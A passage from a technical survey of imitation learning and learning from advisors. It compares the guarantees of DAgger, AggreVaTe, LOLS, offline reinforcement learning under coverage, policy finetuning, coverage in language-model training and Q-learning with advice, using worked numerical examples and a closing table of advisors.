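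For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, DAgger's bound is 1 if u is 1. If a trap makes u equal to 100, the bound is 100, the same as for copying.

The error rate ε is also measured on different states in the two bounds, those the advisor visits for copying and those the learner visits for DAgger. The learner's states are often more varied and change with every new policy, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to reach. With limited data per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For T = 100, this is 10,000 rounds if u is 1 and 100 million if u is 100, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

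In DAgger, each episode begins with a reset, and the guarantee covers only the final policy. A learner on a cliff road may go over the edge many times during training, and the guarantee still holds. DAgger therefore gives no guarantee for a learner that has only one run.

### What recoverability requires

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls u the recoverability parameter. It depends on both the environment and the advisor.

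Suppose a wrong turn puts a car on the grass beside the road. The learner loses about two steps of reward if the advisor can drive back within two steps, but it loses the rest of the episode's reward if the advisor has only driven on tarmac and gets stuck. In the second case, u is as large as if the grass were a trap, even though a better driver could leave it. If the car had gone over a cliff instead, the advisor's skill would make no difference. So u is small only if every mistake can be recovered from and the advisor is able to make the recovery.

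If u stays fixed while the task gets longer, no single action can do lasting damage. Kosoy's theorem, by contrast, allows traps as long as the advisor avoids them. Recoverability requires less of the advisor in normal operation, because the advisor never has to take the best action. But the advisor must also act competently in states it would never have entered itself.

A bad advisor can also have a small u. If an advisor earns nothing from any state, no mistake can make things worse, so u is 0.

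### When the advisor's answers are noisy

DAgger's analysis assumes that the advisor's answers come from the policy the learner should match, but people give inconsistent answers. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an advisor whose answers are random and compares the learner with a policy that always takes the advisor's most likely action. Unlike in Kosoy's inverse setting, that action doesn't have to be optimal.

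This standard can be much higher than the advisor's own performance. Suppose an advisor picks the right action 95% of the time, independently at each step, and one error ruins the episode. The advisor completes a 100-step episode only 0.6% of the time, while a policy that always takes the advisor's most likely action never fails. The learner can remove random errors by asking many times, but if the advisor prefers the wrong action in some state, the learner will learn to take it.

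The number of answers the learner needs depends on the advisor's margin, the gap between the probabilities of its most likely and second most likely actions. If an advisor chooses between two actions 60% to 40%, the margin is 0.2, and the learner can identify the more likely one with 99% confidence by taking the majority of about 130 answers. If the split is 51% to 49%, the margin is one tenth as large and the learner needs about 13,500 answers, roughly a hundred times as many.

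Sekhari and colleagues' learner tracks every model of the advisor that fits the answers so far. It asks the advisor only if these models differ enough that its estimate of the most likely action could be wrong. If the advisor chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the learner can stop asking once it has determined which action is more likely. Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead tries to reproduce the 60–40 split.

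Let m be a threshold for the margin, and let M be the number of times, over all episodes, that the comparison policy would visit a state with a margin below m. If the learner considers a finite set F of models for each step, its total loss is at most of order

T·M + T² · ln|F| / m²,

apart from logarithms and constants. If M is zero, this total hardly grows with the number of episodes, so the loss per episode tends to zero. The bound on the number of questions has an extra factor, the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often the models can still disagree about a new state after agreeing on the earlier ones.

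M counts only the states that the comparison policy visits, so the advisor may be confused everywhere else. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver who is confident in familiar traffic but not in a rare emergency. DAgger's analysis would require the driver to give clear answers in every state the learner might enter, including that emergency.

The weaker condition is enough because, in a deterministic environment, the learner's first departure from the comparison policy must happen in a state that both visit. If the margin there is small, the visit counts toward M. If it is large, the learner soon has enough answers to stop making the mistake. The learner can lose at most T, the length of the episode, from whatever happens after the departure. The bound therefore doesn't need recoverability, but it needs a reset after every episode, because the learner may lose as much as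 T in each of many episodes while it learns.

Recordings of a noisy advisor are far less useful than being able to ask it questions. Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner that can't ask questions may need a number of recordings that grows like 2^T, even if the margin is always above a quarter. If the advisor takes its most likely action 65% of the time, it follows the comparison policy for 20 steps in a row in only about one recording in 5,500. The recordings therefore contain very little information about what to do near the end of that path, whereas a learner that can ask questions can go there and get advice.

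### Doing better than the advisor

DAgger counts all disagreements equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this can favour a disastrous policy. Suppose the advisor would go straight ahead once the car is over a cliff. A policy that drives off the cliff on the first step and then goes straight ahead agrees with the advisor on 99 steps out of 100, so it has the same error rate as a policy that makes one harmless mistake.

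The AggreVaTe algorithm learns the cost of each action. In each training episode, the learner acts until a random moment and tries some action, and then the advisor takes over until the end. The learner records the total cost from that action onwards. Over many episodes, it learns to choose the actions after which the advisor does best. The advisor must be able to take control in the middle of an episode, and the learner must be able to observe the costs or at least have estimates of them. Each episode gives information about only one action, whereas DAgger gets an answer from the advisor at every step.

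Ross and Bagnell's theorem compares the learner with the advisor, but the learner can do better than the advisor. In the three-action environment described earlier, action a keeps the agent in s1, where it earns 1 per step, b wastes a step, and c leads to a trap. An advisor that always plays b earns 50 in an episode of 100 steps. If the learner tries a once and the advisor then takes over, the total is never lower than it would have been with b, and half the time it is higher by 1. The learner therefore comes to prefer a and can earn 100, even though the advisor never plays a. Kosoy had to exclude this advisor because an agent with only one run can't safely try a. In Ross and Bagnell's setting, the learner can also try c, see how much reward it loses, and start again.

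AggreVaTe can fail if the advisor is too good for the learner to follow. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. An expert driver does best on the short road, so the learner heads for it. If the learner can't represent a policy precise enough for that road, it eventually falls, although it could have driven the long one safely. The advisor's costs are a useful guide only if the learner can do roughly as well as the advisor from then on.

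A mediocre advisor causes a different problem. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) study tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence, where a learner makes a series of decisions and a loss measures the quality of the finished result. In an example with the same structure as one of theirs, the learner chooses a or b, then c or d, with these losses:

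| | then c | then d |
|---|---|---|
| first a | 1 | 0.99 |
| first b | 1.01 | 0 |

The advisor chooses a and then c. If the advisor always finishes the sequence, a leads to a loss of 1 and b to a loss of 1.01, so the learner prefers a. At the second decision, the learner finds d better than c. It ends up with a loss of 0.99, although choosing b first would reduce the loss to zero.

Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS, lets the advisor finish some of the trial runs and the learner's current policy finish the others. Once the learner has learned to choose d and its own policy finishes half the runs, the average loss is 0.995 after a and 0.505 after b, so it switches to b. The guarantee limits a weighted combination of regret relative to the advisor and regret relative to policies that differ from the learned policy in a single decision. LOLS may miss improvements that require several changes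 at once.

LOLS also needs more access, because it must try every available action from the same intermediate state and see the final loss each time. A program that labels sentences can easily go back to an earlier word and try another label, but a robot that has fallen usually can't be returned to the same point in the fall to try another action.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies these ideas to language models and argues that mixing the two kinds of guidance causes theoretical problems. It instead trains the learner with a version of AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds, then switches to PPO++, a reinforcement learning method in which the advisor still generates some of the learner's starting states.

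### Combining several advisors

With several advisors, the learner can follow a different one in each state. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, compare the learner with a policy that also looks one step ahead. This policy values each state at the highest reward any of the advisors could earn from there, and chooses the action with the best immediate reward plus value of the next state. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) calls this max-aggregation, and calls the simpler policy of following the best advisor in each state max-following. The learner needs to see rewards to estimate these values, and an advisor must be able to take over from the states the learner reaches.

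As Sekhari and colleagues describe it, this approach assumes that in every state at least one advisor could do well alone until the episode ends. That can fail even when the advisors together have all the skills needed. Suppose one chess player is excellent in openings but loses every endgame, and another is excellent in endgames but loses in the opening. Neither can win from the starting position, so both have a value of zero there. If the opening takes ten moves, looking one step ahead helps only on the tenth.

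Sekhari and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learner a rule for combining the advisors' answers, such as following the majority of those with a large enough margin. If the opening specialist is confident only in openings and the endgame specialist only in endgames, this rule picks the right specialist each time. The rule requires no rewards, but an advisor who is confident and wrong can mislead the learner.

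The best of several advisors may also be worse than the learner. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that max-following would still imitate the least bad advisor in that case. It therefore adds the learner's current policy to the set of advisors, so that the learner follows another advisor only in states where that advisor is better than the learner.

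| Method | Comparison policy | Access needed besides restarts |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | The advisor | The advisor's action in every state visited; no rewards |
| Noisy answers, by Sekhari and colleagues | The advisor's likeliest action | Answers on request; no rewards |
| AggreVaTe, by Ross and Bagnell | The advisor | Costs; an advisor that can take over mid-episode |
| LOLS, by Chang and colleagues | The advisor, and one-decision changes to the learned policy | Final losses; restarts from intermediate states |
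| Max-aggregation, by Cheng and colleagues | The best advisor in each state, improved by looking one step ahead | Rewards; advisors that can take over mid-episode |

### When asking helps at all

Foster and colleagues show that asking questions often has a much smaller advantage over relying on recordings than the gap between T²ε and uTε would imply. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

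Suppose the advisor is deterministic, its policy belongs to a finite set Π that the learner knows, and the total reward in an episode is between 0 and R. After n recordings, with probability at least 1−δ, the copy earns at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

less per episode than the advisor. For R = T = 100, a thousand possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 8,500 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 1. If the episodes become ten times as long and Π stays the same, the same number of recordings still guarantees a loss of at most 1% of the reward. Under the older analysis, the learner would need ten times as many.

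The proof counts whole episodes instead of steps. Until the copy and the advisor first disagree, they visit the same states with the same probabilities, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. The copy loses at most R in an episode with a disagreement and nothing in the others.

Recordings quickly rule out a policy that disagrees with the advisor in many episodes. If it disagrees in 10% of episodes, its chance of fitting 100 recordings perfectly is about one in 38,000. The policy that always errs on the first step contradicts every recording, so a learner that fits the data would never choose it. The bound of T²ε is correct for a given ε, but if a policy errs once in 1% of its episodes, ε is only 0.0001 and the bound is 1.

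Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive learner can improve on this rate for every set of policies, even if u is 1. To see why, suppose the learner doesn't know the right action in a certain state, and one episode in n is spent entirely in that state. In n training episodes, the learner has about a 37% chance of never seeing the state, so it can't ask about it. If it then guesses wrong, it loses T reward in one episode in n, or T/n per episode on average.

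Asking does help if the learner uses a separate policy for each step and can't apply what it learns at one step to the next. Then ln|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the bound for copying grows like T² again. Apart from logarithms and constants, a version of DAgger replaces R with u in the bound, which improves it by a factor of 100 if T is 100 and u is 1. But Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical work uses the same parameters at every step.

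Foster and colleagues' result extends to random advisors. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, because Foster and colleagues require the copy only to match the advisor's performance, noise included, while Sekhari and colleagues require the learner to remove the noise. Matching a random advisor is still harder than matching a deterministic one. For T = 100, limiting the loss to 1 can take on the order of 10,000 · ln|Π| recordings. This falls to about 100 · ln|Π| if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected outcome by more than about 1. In the worst case, asking the advisor questions doesn't improve on these rates either.

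In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total the same. Copies of the expert didn't get noticeably worse with longer episodes, and in Beamrider they got slightly better. In a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order, copies did get worse as the sequences grew, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the task needing a more complex policy. Each copy had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy exactly, which isn't assured when the expert is a human.

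Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and construct three cases where it does. In one, the advisor's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A learner trained on recordings has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. In another, the advisor also reveals how good each action is, and AggreVaTe needs only a few episodes where DAgger needs many.

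In the remaining case, there is a state that the advisor never visits, but its answer there would reveal which policy it is following. Recordings of the advisor never include this state, and DAgger does not direct the learner to it, but a learner that goes there deliberately can identify the advisor's policy almost at once. This works even if mistakes are unrecoverable, provided that the advisor answers correctly in a state it would never visit.

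All these comparisons assume that Π contains the advisor's policy. If the best policy in Π disagrees with the advisor on 1% of the steps, more recordings may not help. Foster and colleagues show that the loss from copying can then grow like T²ε again, unless the best policy is close to the advisor in a stricter sense that applies to whole episodes. DAgger's bound of uTε doesn't require a perfect match, so DAgger has the advantage if its error rate in the learner's own states is also low and the advisor can recover from the learner's mistakes.

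## The view that advice need only include good behaviour

DAgger and its successors need an advisor that acts well in whatever states the learner reaches. A learner that sees rewards and can tolerate failures may need much less, because it can notice which of the advisor's actions led to high rewards and keep only those. The advisor may even act disastrously most of the time, provided it acts well often enough for the learner to find the good behaviour. Theorists call this condition coverage.

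Other results require even less of the advice, because the learner can test it and ignore it if it turns out to be bad. In both cases, the learner has to make mistakes to learn what to avoid, so these results depend on a restart or some other way of undoing the damage.

### Measuring coverage

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. It has to choose a policy from this record without acting itself. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, judge such a record by how well it covers the behaviour of an optimal policy. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the record that shows this action in this state. The concentrability coefficient C\* is the smallest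 number for which

d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C\* for every state s and action a.

If C\* is 10, everything the optimal policy does appears in the record at least a tenth as often as it would if the optimal policy had produced the record. C\* is 1 if the optimal policy did produce it, and infinite if the record leaves out something the optimal policy does. Actions that the optimal policy never takes don't affect C\*, so it doesn't directly limit how bad the advisor's mistakes can be. Earlier theory often required a record that covers every possible policy, which is far more demanding.

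Suppose the advisor in the three-action environment plays a half the time in s1 and c, which leads to the trap, the other half. It lasts two steps on average and earns about 2, whereas always playing a would earn 100 for γ = 0.99. Suppose also that someone repeatedly returns the advisor to s1 to collect a record of its behaviour. Weighted by the discount factor, about 98% of the record shows it in the trap, and about 1% shows it playing a in s1. The optimal policy stays in s1 and always plays a, so C\* is about 101. This advisor is far from sane and not worth copying, but its record still contains what a learner needs to know, which is that a earns 1 and leads back to s1.

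### Learning from a bad advisor's record

Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the advisor's record can fail badly. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of ½, and each of 100 others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The advisor pulled the good lever 900 times and each of the others once. At least one of the others almost certainly gave 1 on its only pull, so the learner picks a lever whose true average reward is ¼. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this kind of error can reduce the expected reward by nearly 0.3 per pull however long the record is, even if 91% of it shows the best action.

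Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average. For an action that appears n times in the record, the penalty in a bandit problem is

√( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2n) ),

where |A| is the number of actions and δ sets the chance of error. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.08 for the good lever and 2.5 for a lever with a single pull. The good lever then scores 0.42 and a lucky one −1.5. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the learner avoids whatever it knows too little about.

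With this penalty, coverage is enough. In a bandit problem, the learner's loss after N recorded pulls is at most 2√(C\* ln(2|A|/δ)/N) with probability at least 1−2δ, provided that N is at least 8C\* ln(1/δ). For Kosoy's random advisor with ten levers, only one of which gives any reward, C\* is 10. With δ = 0.05, the bound falls just below 1 after 240 recorded pulls, and any loss below 1 means that the learner has found the right lever. So a learner that has only watched an advisor averaging a reward of 0.1 per pull will, with probability at least 90%, get a reward of 1 per pull.

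MDPs are harder because an action also has to be judged by where it leads. The algorithm works backwards from estimated values, subtracting a penalty at every stage, and its loss in total discounted reward is at most of order

√( S C\* / ((1−γ)⁵ N) ),

where S is the number of states and logarithms are left out. A record from an advisor with twice the coefficient has to be twice as long. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method loses at least on the order of √(S(C\*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N).

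For the ruinous advisor with a C\* of 101, limiting the loss to 10 out of 100 takes about 3×10¹⁰ entries by the upper bound and 3×10⁶ by the lower bound, ignoring constants. Both are far more entries than anyone would want to see before concluding that c is a mistake.

If the record doesn't cover an optimal policy, the method can still perform about as well as any policy the record does cover, much as Kosoy's agent can perform about as well as a reference policy.

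Seeing rewards also lets a learner avoid copying the advisor's mistakes. Suppose an advisor is always right except in one situation, which comes up 10% of the time and in which it takes the wrong action 51% of the time. A learner that copies the advisor's most common action will always be wrong in that situation. But the advisor still takes the right action there 49% of the time, so C\* is only about 2, and a learner that sees rewards can learn from those cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that copying the most common action can leave a permanent loss for any C\* above 1, as long as there is more than one state. Their own method doesn't require knowing C\* in advance, and when C\* is extremely close to 1, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it does when a learner copies an expert.

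The learner in this setting causes no failures while it learns, but the theorem assumes that the entries in the record are independent draws from μ. A single run of the ruinous advisor would spend about two steps in s1 and the rest in the trap. Producing a useful record therefore means restarting the advisor hundreds of times, with almost every run ending in the trap, so offline learning avoids failures by the learner only by relying on the advisor's earlier ones.

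### When the learner can also explore

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner act for itself as well as use an advisor, which the paper calls a reference policy. The task consists of episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and the goal is a policy whose total reward per episode is within a small margin ε of the best possible. The paper's version of C\* compares the optimal policy's visits with the advisor's separately at each step of the episode.

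The learner can simply let the advisor run and then learn from the record. Xie and colleagues improve the pessimistic method so that, for small enough ε, this takes about

H³ S C\* / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. It can also ignore the advisor and explore on its own, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes with the best known methods. One would expect a clever mixture of the two to beat both, but Xie and colleagues prove that it can't in the worst case. Any algorithm needs on the order of

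H³ S min{C\*, A} / ε²

episodes for some problem with the given C\*.

The problems in the proof amount to about HS separate bandit problems. In each one, the best action is among the first K, where K is the smaller of C\* and A, and the advisor chooses at random among those K. The advisor's behaviour shows only that the other actions aren't worth trying, so the learner still has to try all K. With 100 actions and an advisor that narrows them down to 5, the learner saves a factor of 20. If C\* is larger than the number of actions, the guarantee for learning from the advisor is worse than the guarantee for learning without one.

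For example, the ruinous advisor has a ½¹⁰ chance of still being in s1 at step 10 and playing a, so the step-by-step coefficient is already 1,024 for a ten-step episode, even though there are only three actions to choose from. The coefficient was 101 in the discounted setting because the learner can apply what it sees at the first step to every later step. Xie and colleagues allow the effects of actions to change from step to step, so the learner has to see good behaviour at each step separately. A learner that ignores this advisor and explores instead will fall into the trap in some episodes, which is acceptable only because of the restarts.

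An advisor can also be good for only part of the task. Suppose its coefficient is C for the first h steps and could be infinite after that, like that of the chess player who is excellent in openings and loses every endgame. Xie and colleagues' algorithm lets the advisor play the first h steps while the learner explores the rest. It then records more of the advisor's openings and learns from them, using what it now knows about the value of the positions they lead to. For small ε, this takes about

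[ H² h S C + (H−h)³ S A C² ] / ε²

episodes. With 100 steps, ten actions and an advisor that covers the first 90 steps with C = 2, this comes to 1.84 million times S/ε². Exploring without the advisor takes 10 million times S/ε². Another option would be to have the advisor play at random in the last ten steps, so that its coefficient is finite. But the coefficient could then grow by a factor of up to 10¹⁰, which would make the record useless.

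### Actions, states and whole sequences

Coverage can refer to single actions, to the states in which they matter, or to entire sequences of actions, and an advisor's coverage can differ greatly between these. If an advisor chooses the right one of ten actions with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps, it covers each action well, since it takes the right one a tenth as often as an optimal policy would. But it produces the complete right sequence only once in 10¹⁰ tries on average.

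How much this matters depends on what the advisor's errors do. Suppose the ten steps are ten rooms in a row. A wrong action loses the reward in that room, but the door to the next room opens anyway. The advisor then visits every room in every episode, and C\* is 10. In a hundred episodes, it takes the right action in each room about ten times. The learner sees which action brought the reward in each room and combines these actions into a sequence that the advisor has almost certainly never produced. Errors that the advisor can undo on the way have a similar effect, because it still reaches the later states often.

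Now suppose the ten steps are the digits of a code, where a wrong digit can't be corrected and the only reward comes at the end, for a correct code. The advisor reaches the last digit with everything right so far only once in 10⁹ episodes, so it covers the later states as poorly as it covers the whole sequence, and C\* is 10¹⁰. It covers actions as well as before, but this doesn't help. Unless something hints that a digit is right, the learner gets no useful feedback until it or the advisor happens to enter the full code.

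A sane advisor's minimum probability ε applies only to actions. Kosoy's agent doesn't need the advisor to reach the important states because it uses its list of hypotheses to work out which states are worth reaching and goes there itself. When an agent has neither such a list nor intermediate rewards, good coverage of actions can help very little.

### The pretrained model as an advisor

Coverage of whole sequences has become important in the theory of language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics. During reinforcement learning, the base model is the advisor, because the learner starts from its answers.

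The simplest way to improve on a base model is Best-of-N, which draws N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model answers correctly once in a thousand tries, a thousand draws include a correct answer 63% of the time, and five thousand draws do so more than 99% of the time. Best-of-N requires no further training, but it needs a way to recognise the correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

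Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a model is prepared for this. Let π be a policy that gives good answers and π̂ the trained model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random question and y is an answer to it drawn from π. It is the share of good answers that the model gives at most one Nth as often as π does. Suppose there is one correct answer to each question, and the model gives it with probability 1/10 for 80% of the questions, 1/1,000 for 15% and one in a million for the remaining 5%. Cov_100 is then 20% and Cov_10,000 is 5%. The largest ratio, which is what a coefficient like C\* would record, is a million, although ten thousand draws are enough for 95% of the questions.

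Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if the model's coverage profile is good, and only then. With on the order of N draws, Best-of-N's success rate is lower than π's by roughly Cov_N.

They then ask whether ordinary pretraining produces coverage. The usual measure of progress is cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns more probability to real text. Its gap from the best possible value is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π/π̂) over text from the data distribution. A low KL divergence guarantees coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e). But the divergence for a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length. If it is 5, this bound suggests one needs about e⁵¹, or 1.4×10²², draws to get Cov_N down to 0.1.

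This is too pessimistic, because a few rare omissions can dominate the average. Suppose one kind of text makes up a thousandth of the data but is missing from the training sample, so the model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model still covers 99.9% of what it should. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, without the same dependence on length. In their experiments with a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept improving, and for large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether Best-of-N would succeed.

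The theorem assumes that good answers are reasonably common in the training data. Coverage is also hard to check, because computing it requires the true probabilities of the data, which are usually unknown.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Best-of-N only selects among the base model's answers. A learner that updates the model as it goes might find good answers that the base model hardly ever gives. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show that whether it can do so efficiently depends on whether efficiency is measured by the number of answers that somebody has to grade or the number that the model has to generate.

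They use the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. The best policy here maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, so a small β lets the learner move far from where it started. Their learner also has d numerical features describing each answer. These features determine the rewards, up to a constant for each question, and the form of the policies the learner considers. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model.

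A standard method that keeps sampling from its current policy can need about as many graded answers as the coverage ratio. Methods that deliberately look for informative answers can succeed with on the order of d²/ε² graded answers, however poor the coverage, because the learner also uses each grade to learn about other answers with similar features. But nobody knows how to run these methods efficiently.

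Foster and colleagues prove that one can't avoid this cost entirely. If d is large enough, any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling must either have an eighth of all possible answers graded or draw a number of samples at least of order

min{ coverage ratio, e^(1/(2β)) },

for rewards that vary by at most 1. In the proof, the algorithm has to find a single hidden answer. It can search blindly through the possible policies, which takes exponentially long in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the answer turns up.

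Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few grades and comes close to this limit on samples. It draws many answers from the base model but has an answer graded only if its features differ enough from those of the answers already graded. With d features, such answers soon run out, so the number of grades stays small however many answers it draws. It then estimates the reward from the grades and draws more answers from the base model, keeping those with high estimated rewards more often. It ignores the estimate where the graded answers provide too little information. So if a good answer is a million times rarer under the base model than under the best policy, the computer has to generate on the order of a million answers, but a person may have to grade only a small fraction of them.

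The coverage ratio for whole answers can be impractically large even for a decent model. If the base model gives each right token a probability of ½, a right answer of 50 tokens has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The ratio for single tokens is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm whose computation depends on this smaller ratio. It works backwards from the end of the answer and collects informative beginnings from which to continue. This requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token, which provides the kind of hint missing in the ten-digit code. They call the result a proof of concept because the amount of computation depends heavily on other quantities.

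The algorithm also has to return to partial answers it has visited before. This is easy with text, because one can paste in the start of an answer and let the model continue. Foster and colleagues extend the result to other MDPs only if the learner can reset the environment to earlier states, as LOLS also requires. Even the methods that work with whole answers assume that the learner can try many answers and discard the failures, which is realistic for a proof but not for an instruction that someone has already carried out.

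Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that real training runs depend on coverage in this way. In 2025 experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, a model's Best-of-N results strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues add that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods such as GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, but that this is less well understood than for Best-of-N. The correlation fits the theory, but neither it nor the lower bound shows that training can never bring out an answer the base model almost never gives. The lower bound describes at least how much work it takes to find such an answer, and a large enough budget or useful intermediate rewards might make finding it feasible.

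### Choosing among advisors without trusting them

A learner can also protect itself from bad advice by having several advisors and finding out which is best. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) give the learner m policies, for example trading strategies from different experts, with no information about their quality, and all but one can be terrible.

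For each policy, the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far. It runs the policy with the highest total until that policy's overall running time has doubled, and then compares again. Frequent switching would be wasteful, because a policy may need a while to recover from the state the previous one left. If a policy earns less than its margin allows, the learner drops it. The learner works in ever longer rounds, each starting with all m policies restored and with wider margins, in case the earlier margins were too narrow. It keeps the averages from earlier rounds and does not reset the environment.

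After T steps, with probability at least 1−δ, the regret relative to the best of the m policies is at most

24(f(T)+1) · √( 3Tm ln(T/δ) )

plus smaller terms. Here f(T) is the learner's slowly growing guess at how much reward the best policy can lose through a bad starting state, and the bound holds once the guess is high enough. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, since the learner only compares totals. But the constants are large. With five policies, f(T) = 10 and δ = 0.05, the average loss is certain to be below 0.1 per step only after about 2.6 billion steps.

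This is the only guarantee in this group that holds for a single run without resets, but it needs another assumption in their place. Azar and colleagues assume that the best policy earns the same long-run average from every state and that no other policy in the set does better from any state. In the three-action environment, no policy meets this condition, because even the one that always plays a earns nothing if it starts in the trap. The condition is a form of recoverability. Bad advisors may behave in any way, provided that the best one can always recover from the states they lead to. If one of the five policies plays c, the learner will eventually try it, and comparing policies after that will not help.

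The learner also settles on the best of the m policies and improves no further, even if all of them are mediocre. It has to choose one policy for the whole task, whereas max-following can switch advisors from state to state.

### Advice as value estimates

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies an advisor that estimates values instead of choosing actions. Before the first episode, the advisor gives the learner a prediction Q̃(s, a) of the optimal value Q\*(s, a) for every state, action and step. These predictions might come from an imperfect simulator of a robot's surroundings or from an earlier clinical trial.

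An advisor can be accurate about almost every action and still not help the learner. Suppose one of a hundred actions earns 1 and each of the others earns slightly less, 1−Δ. If the advisor predicts 1−Δ for all of them, it is wrong only about the best one, so the learner has to search through all hundred as if it had no advice. Suppose instead that the advisor is right about every action except one of the worse ones, which it rates far too highly. The learner tries the overrated action, finds it disappointing and turns to the best one. Its regret is about a hundredth of what it was in the first case, although the advisor made one error in both.

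Golowich and Moitra therefore require what they call distillation. In its exact form, and if each state has a single best action, that action's estimate must be at least as high as its true value:

Q̃(s, π\*(s)) ≥ Q\*(s, π\*(s)), at every step and in every state s.

An approximate version requires only at least one nearly optimal action whose value the advisor doesn't underrate by much. The condition allows the advisor to overrate bad actions, but each such error slows the learner. The fooling set F contains the combinations of state, action and step whose estimates are high enough to compete with the best action but shouldn't be, including best actions that the advisor overrates.

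Without advice, the usual regret bound over T steps is of order √(SAT), ignoring logarithms and powers of the episode length H. If the learner knows that the estimates satisfy distillation, the size of the fooling set F replaces SA. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 combinations in F, the bound falls by a factor of ten.

The learner may not know whether it can trust the estimates. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm therefore has a setting λ between 0 and 1, and the same run comes with two guarantees, again leaving out powers of H and logarithms:

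- for any estimates whatsoever, regret of order √(SAT/λ);
- for estimates that satisfy distillation, regret of order √(λSAT) + √(|F|T).

With λ = 1/100, the first term is a tenth as large if the advice is good, but the bound is ten times as large if the advice is bad. With the smallest λ allowed and perfect estimates, regret grows with T only through logarithms, but the guarantee for bad advice becomes empty. No setting gives both the full benefit of good advice and full protection from bad advice.

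In a bandit problem, the learner explores for a share λ of the time as if it had no advice, which gives it a chance to discover a good action that the advisor has underrated. Throughout, it keeps an upper and a lower limit for the value of each action, based on its own experience. If the advisor's estimate lies outside these limits, the learner moves it to the nearest one. After the exploration phase, it chooses the action with the highest corrected estimate. In a task with several steps, errors at one step also distort the value estimates at earlier steps, so the algorithm corrects the estimates more carefully and lets the exploration phase end at a different time in each state.

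The fallback bound is sublinear in T for a fixed λ even if the estimates are chosen to make the learner fail. But it sums regret over many episodes, and the learner discovers that an action is overrated by taking it. If the action leads into a trap, the learner loses the rest of that episode and starts the next one better informed. Distillation permits advice that overrates bad actions, an error that an agent without resets can't recover from. Such an agent would need almost the opposite assurance from its advisor, that no ruinous action is rated highly, even if some good ones are underrated.

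## What each condition guarantees and where it fails

The small three-action process used earlier shows where the conditions on an advisor conflict. An agent in state s1 earns 1 per step. Action a keeps it there, b makes it go one step without reward, and c sends it to a trap where it never earns reward again. In every other state all actions have the same effect, so only the advisor's policy in s1 matters.

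### Four advisors for one task

In each pair of figures below, the left one is for γ = 0.99 (a horizon of 100 steps) and the right one is for γ = 0.9999 (10,000 steps).

| Advisor | Choices in s1 | Value | C\* | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | a 0.1, b 0.9 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 19 / 19 | 52 / 5,262 |
| Fallible | a 0.999, c 0.001 | 0.91 / 0.09 | 1.1 / 11 | 90 / 908 |
| Idle | always b | 0.50 / 0.50 | infinite | 49 / 4,999 |
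| Random | a, b and c equally | 0.03 / 0.0003 | 103 / 10,003 | 1.9 / 2.0 |

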